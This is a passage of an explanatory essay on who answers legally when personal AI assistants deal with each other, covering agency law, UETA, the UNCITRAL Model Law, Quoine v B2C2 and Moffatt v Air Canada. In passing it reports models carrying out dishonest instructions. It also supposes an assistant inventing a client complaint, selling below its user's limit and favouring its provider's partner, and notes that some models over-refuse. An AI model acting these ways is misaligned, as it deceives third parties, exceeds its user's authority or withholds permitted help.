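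Delegation can also make people less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the number they reported after a die roll, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, about 75% were honest. When they only gave the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

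People had to give the machine an explicit rule to make it lie in one case, but only had to nudge it towards profit in the other. A vague goal apparently let people benefit from a lie without asking for one. The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. People didn't always ask the models to cheat more than they asked other people to, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

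If Ana tells her assistant to get the report by Thursday "whatever it takes", it may similarly invent a complaint from the client without her asking it to. A rule that held people responsible only for lies they had explicitly requested would therefore reward vague instructions. However, lying to a researcher about a die isn't the same as lying to a colleague, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the effect of delegation on honesty as an open question.

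### What the law expects of human representatives

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI assistants with people who act for others under agency law. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked, including implied authority for whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. If you ask someone to send a document overnight for up to $100, they can choose the courier. If they spend $150 without authority, they may owe you the extra $50.

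The principal can also be liable for acts they never authorized. An agent has apparent authority when the principal has led an outsider to believe the agent may act, for instance by giving the agent a job title and business cards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the outsider must have reasonably relied on what the principal said or did. According to the paper, principals usually try to avoid liability by arguing that nobody was their agent or that the agent exceeded its authority.

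Ana's mandate is private, so it would do little to defeat a claim of apparent authority. If she has let her assistant settle dates with Ben for six months, he has good reason to think it can settle this one. Her position would be stronger if she had told him at the start that she must confirm any date after Friday.

The comparison with a human agent fails when the assistant would have to pay. A human agent implicitly promises outsiders that they have authority to act for someone, and outsiders can sue the agent if that isn't true. An agent who hides that they are acting for someone else can become personally liable for the deal. This liability gives human agents a reason to be careful, but software faces no such risk. Software also can't agree to act for someone, as a legal agent must, so courts can only use agency law as an analogy or apply its rules to the people and companies involved.

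### Deals between two assistants

Deadlines between colleagues usually aren't contracts, so most of this law wouldn't apply to the report. Suppose instead that Ana asks her assistant to sell her bike for at least $200, and it accepts $150 from Ben's assistant.

In most of the United States, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's article *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers dealings between two assistants. In the version reproduced in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Ana therefore can't escape the sale just because she never saw the offer.

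The Act covers business, commercial and government transactions, including private sales. One official comment gives the example of one person selling another a car for $2,000 through an auction site. The comments treat an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, but left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent when such programs appeared.

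Under section 15 of the Act, a person can receive a message without knowing that it has arrived. If Ben's assistant fails to mention a notice about a purchase from Ana, he may still have legally received it. Ben, rather than Ana, would then bear the consequences of his assistant's reading errors.

Section 10 sometimes lets a person cancel an order if they made a slip while dealing with somebody else's software, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, and the software gave them no chance to correct it. This doesn't help when the assistant makes the slip. Then the general law of mistake applies, unless the two people had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors in transmission and only one of them used it. In that case, the one who used it can cancel a record containing an error the procedure would have caught.

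The United Nations commission on trade law published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It was written with AI systems in mind, but has legal force only where a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents people from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's actions according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, it attributes them to the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected.

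The bike sale would therefore count as Ana's act. But Article 7 doesn't determine who has to pay for what, and under the Model Law, other law governs any claim she has against the company that makes her assistant. The Model Law also leaves agency law in place, so whether her assistant had authority to sell below $200 could still matter.

### When one side knows something is wrong

Most legal systems don't let someone exploit an obvious error, but with two assistants it is hard to say who noticed it. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide this for two trading programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault in a cryptocurrency exchange's software had caused other traders' accounts to buy from B2C2's program at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sued after the exchange, Quoine, reversed the trades on its own initiative (RPC, *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency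 related trial*, 2021).

The court held that the programs had formed contracts, although neither side knew about the trades in advance. A contract could still be invalid if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew of the mistake. Since no person had been thinking about the trades as they happened, the court asked whether B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the program's offer, and had tried to take advantage of this. The relevant period ran from when the program was written until the trades took place, so the test also covered someone who discovered an error later and left the program running.

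The majority ruled for B2C2, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed, reasoning that any sensible trader who saw such prices would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

Both programs in that case were deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input. Language models often don't. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how the rules on mistake should apply to such systems. It is also unclear who counts as the programmer. It could be the company that trained Ben's assistant, which knew nothing about Ana's bike, or Ben, who wrote the brief. The court also referred to the person running a program, so Ben's knowledge seems more relevant. If he had told his assistant to accept immediately whenever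 a seller left a zero off the price, Ana would have a good argument.

But the court's test helps only with mistakes about the terms, such as Ana's assistant writing $15 instead of $150. If it accepted $150 because it misjudged what the bike was worth, the sale would probably stand. If it ignored her limit of $200, the dispute would mostly be about whether it had authority to agree to the price.

The Model Law's optional Article 8 goes further. Under it, Ben couldn't rely on an action by Ana's assistant if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and he knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. Both conditions are hard to apply to assistants. In Liu's tests, nearly half of the agreements that models reached violated the models' instructions in some way. The better known such failures become, the harder it is for Ana to argue that she couldn't have expected one.

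The condition about Ben's knowledge is also hard to apply, for example when his assistant notes that $150 is suspiciously cheap but doesn't tell him. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine what a person knows or intends when a system acts for them, but decided to leave this to judges.

Businesses can settle some of these questions in advance in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for the European Law Institute, contains three definitions of an "unexpected outcome" that they could use. An outcome could count as unexpected if it falls outside the limits in the contract, if neither side could reasonably expect it, or if it departs from the settings the user chose.

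The choice of definition could decide who loses $50 on the bike. The sale at $150 was unexpected under Ana's settings, which had a minimum of $200, but normal under a contract that let the assistants agree on any price. The contract's limits are fairer to the other side because both people can read them. Ben couldn't have seen Ana's minimum, and a seller could invent one afterwards.

### False statements that aren't part of a deal

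An assistant can also cause a loss by getting a fact wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, a man booked a flight after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had wrongly suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

The Canadian tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. It made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages. According to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. Business Law Today points out that the ruling isn't a court decision.

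Moffatt read the chatbot's answer himself. If his own assistant had read it and given him a summary, he would also have had to show that the error came from the airline. The tribunal reasoned that customers can't be expected to check one part of a website against another. That reasoning might be less persuasive if the customer's assistant could compare every page in seconds.

The ruling is also a poor guide to disputes between individuals, because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care based on their commercial relationship. Ana might not owe Ben the same duty if her assistant gave him the wrong time for a party and he wasted a taxi fare.

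California has since ruled out the argument that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. In a case with two assistants, the law might stop Ana, Ben and both companies from blaming the software, but each could still blame the other three.

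No court seems to have ruled yet on a false statement or an unauthorized deal between two people's personal assistants. Until one does, the answers depend on cases where at least one side was a company or both sides used much simpler software.

### Whether the other person has to be told

Disclosure helps people decide whom to hold responsible. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables for resale. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and doesn't know whom to charge. Riedl and Desai want assistants to reveal both that they are AI and whom they act for.

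Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, whose duties began to apply in August 2026, requires less than this. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless that is obvious. Companies that make text generators must also mark the output in a way that software can detect, unless the tool only assists with standard editing. A separate duty to label AI-written text applies only to text published to inform the public, so it wouldn't cover Ana's email.

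These rules fit badly when both people use assistants. The duty to inform people covers systems that interact directly with them, but Ana's assistant may interact only with Ben's. Ben's assistant could detect the hidden mark and tell him, but Article 50 doesn't require it to. The duty to inform falls on the company that makes the assistant, and the Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. Ana may therefore have no duty under the Act to tell a friend that she uses an assistant.

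A 2018 California law applies to people who use bots, but only when they intend to deceive someone in California into thinking the bot is human in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote, so it wouldn't cover most private messages. The Model Law creates no disclosure duty of its own, but preserves any that exist elsewhere. Its guide lists information that such duties might cover, including who is using the system, whether it has malfunctioned, and logs of what it did.

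### Four ways to divide responsibility

The simplest proposal is that principals answer for their own assistants. Ana chose to use one, benefits from it, and can limit what it does. Ben can't see her instructions or choose a safer product for her. If she could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones, others would have little reason to deal with her assistant. Riedl and Desai make the same argument about human agents.

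This proposal makes Ana responsible for many failures she has little control over. Her assistant can break even a carefully written mandate unless she checks every message. The proposal also makes Ben responsible for omissions by his assistant that he has little chance of noticing.

A second proposal would put more responsibility on the provider, the company that makes the assistant. The provider can find a fault across many conversations and fix it for everyone, while Ana sees only her own. The provider may also have caused the fault on purpose. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping assistant that buys an item for $450 when it is available elsewhere for $425, because the provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. The customer, who had set a limit of $500, may never find out. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty.

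The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* partly addresses this with rules on suppliers' liability to third parties. The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that suppliers must let consumers confirm or object to an assistant's actions in advance, or opt out of this control. Under Article 22, an assistant's actions don't fully count as the consumer's if they depart from what one could reasonably expect.

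At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this was fair to traders, who can't predict when a customer's assistant will misbehave. Tang and a European Commission official, Dirk Staudenmayer, also worried that the rules could discourage innovation. Making providers liable for every false statement could also hurt people like Ana. A provider can't know whether three reports were late, so it might make the assistant refuse to pass on any complaint. Some models already refuse too much when they represent someone.

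Responsibility could instead fall on the deployer, the organization that puts the assistant into use. If Ana and Ben's employer switched on assistants for the whole office, it chose the product, set the permissions and can train its staff. *Moffatt* is the clearest precedent, because the airline was held responsible for the chatbot it had put on its website. But an employer can supervise assistants closely only by reading much of its employees' mail, including any message in which Ana mentions another job offer. People who use a personal assistant at home are their own deployers.

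The last proposal would divide liability according to who could have prevented the error, using logs as evidence. A useful log would contain Ana's brief, the draft, any approval, the message as sent, and the summary that Ben saw. If the brief was correct and the draft was false, her assistant's provider would pay, though perhaps less if she had approved the draft. If the message was correct and the summary was false, Ben would seek compensation from his own assistant's provider.

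This comes closest to matching responsibility with control, but the evidence may be hard to get. The companies hold most of the logs and could be the ones at fault. UNCITRAL's guide warns that information about a system may be unavailable or legally protected. The logs would also contain the secrets that Ana's mandate was meant to keep from Ben. Paying experts to compare two companies' records isn't worth it for a dispute over $50 or a missed deadline.

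For most everyday dealings, it seems best to let Ben hold Ana to what her assistant told him, unless he knew or should have known that something was wrong. Ana could then claim her loss from the provider if the log shows that her assistant ignored a clear instruction. For the bike, Ben would pay $150 and the provider would owe Ana $50, as a human agent who exceeded their authority might. Ben would bear the consequences of his own assistant's summary in his dealings with Ana, and could make a similar claim against its provider. The Model Law allows for this arrangement because it separates the question of whose act it was from the question of who finally pays. But users would need a quick way to claim small sums, and providers' terms of service may try to exclude such claims.

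Compensation wouldn't repair the damage if Ben had spent a week believing the client had complained about him. Ana didn't write that sentence, but only she can convincingly tell him that she never thought it. She should tell him herself as soon as she finds out, and tell anyone her assistant copied in.
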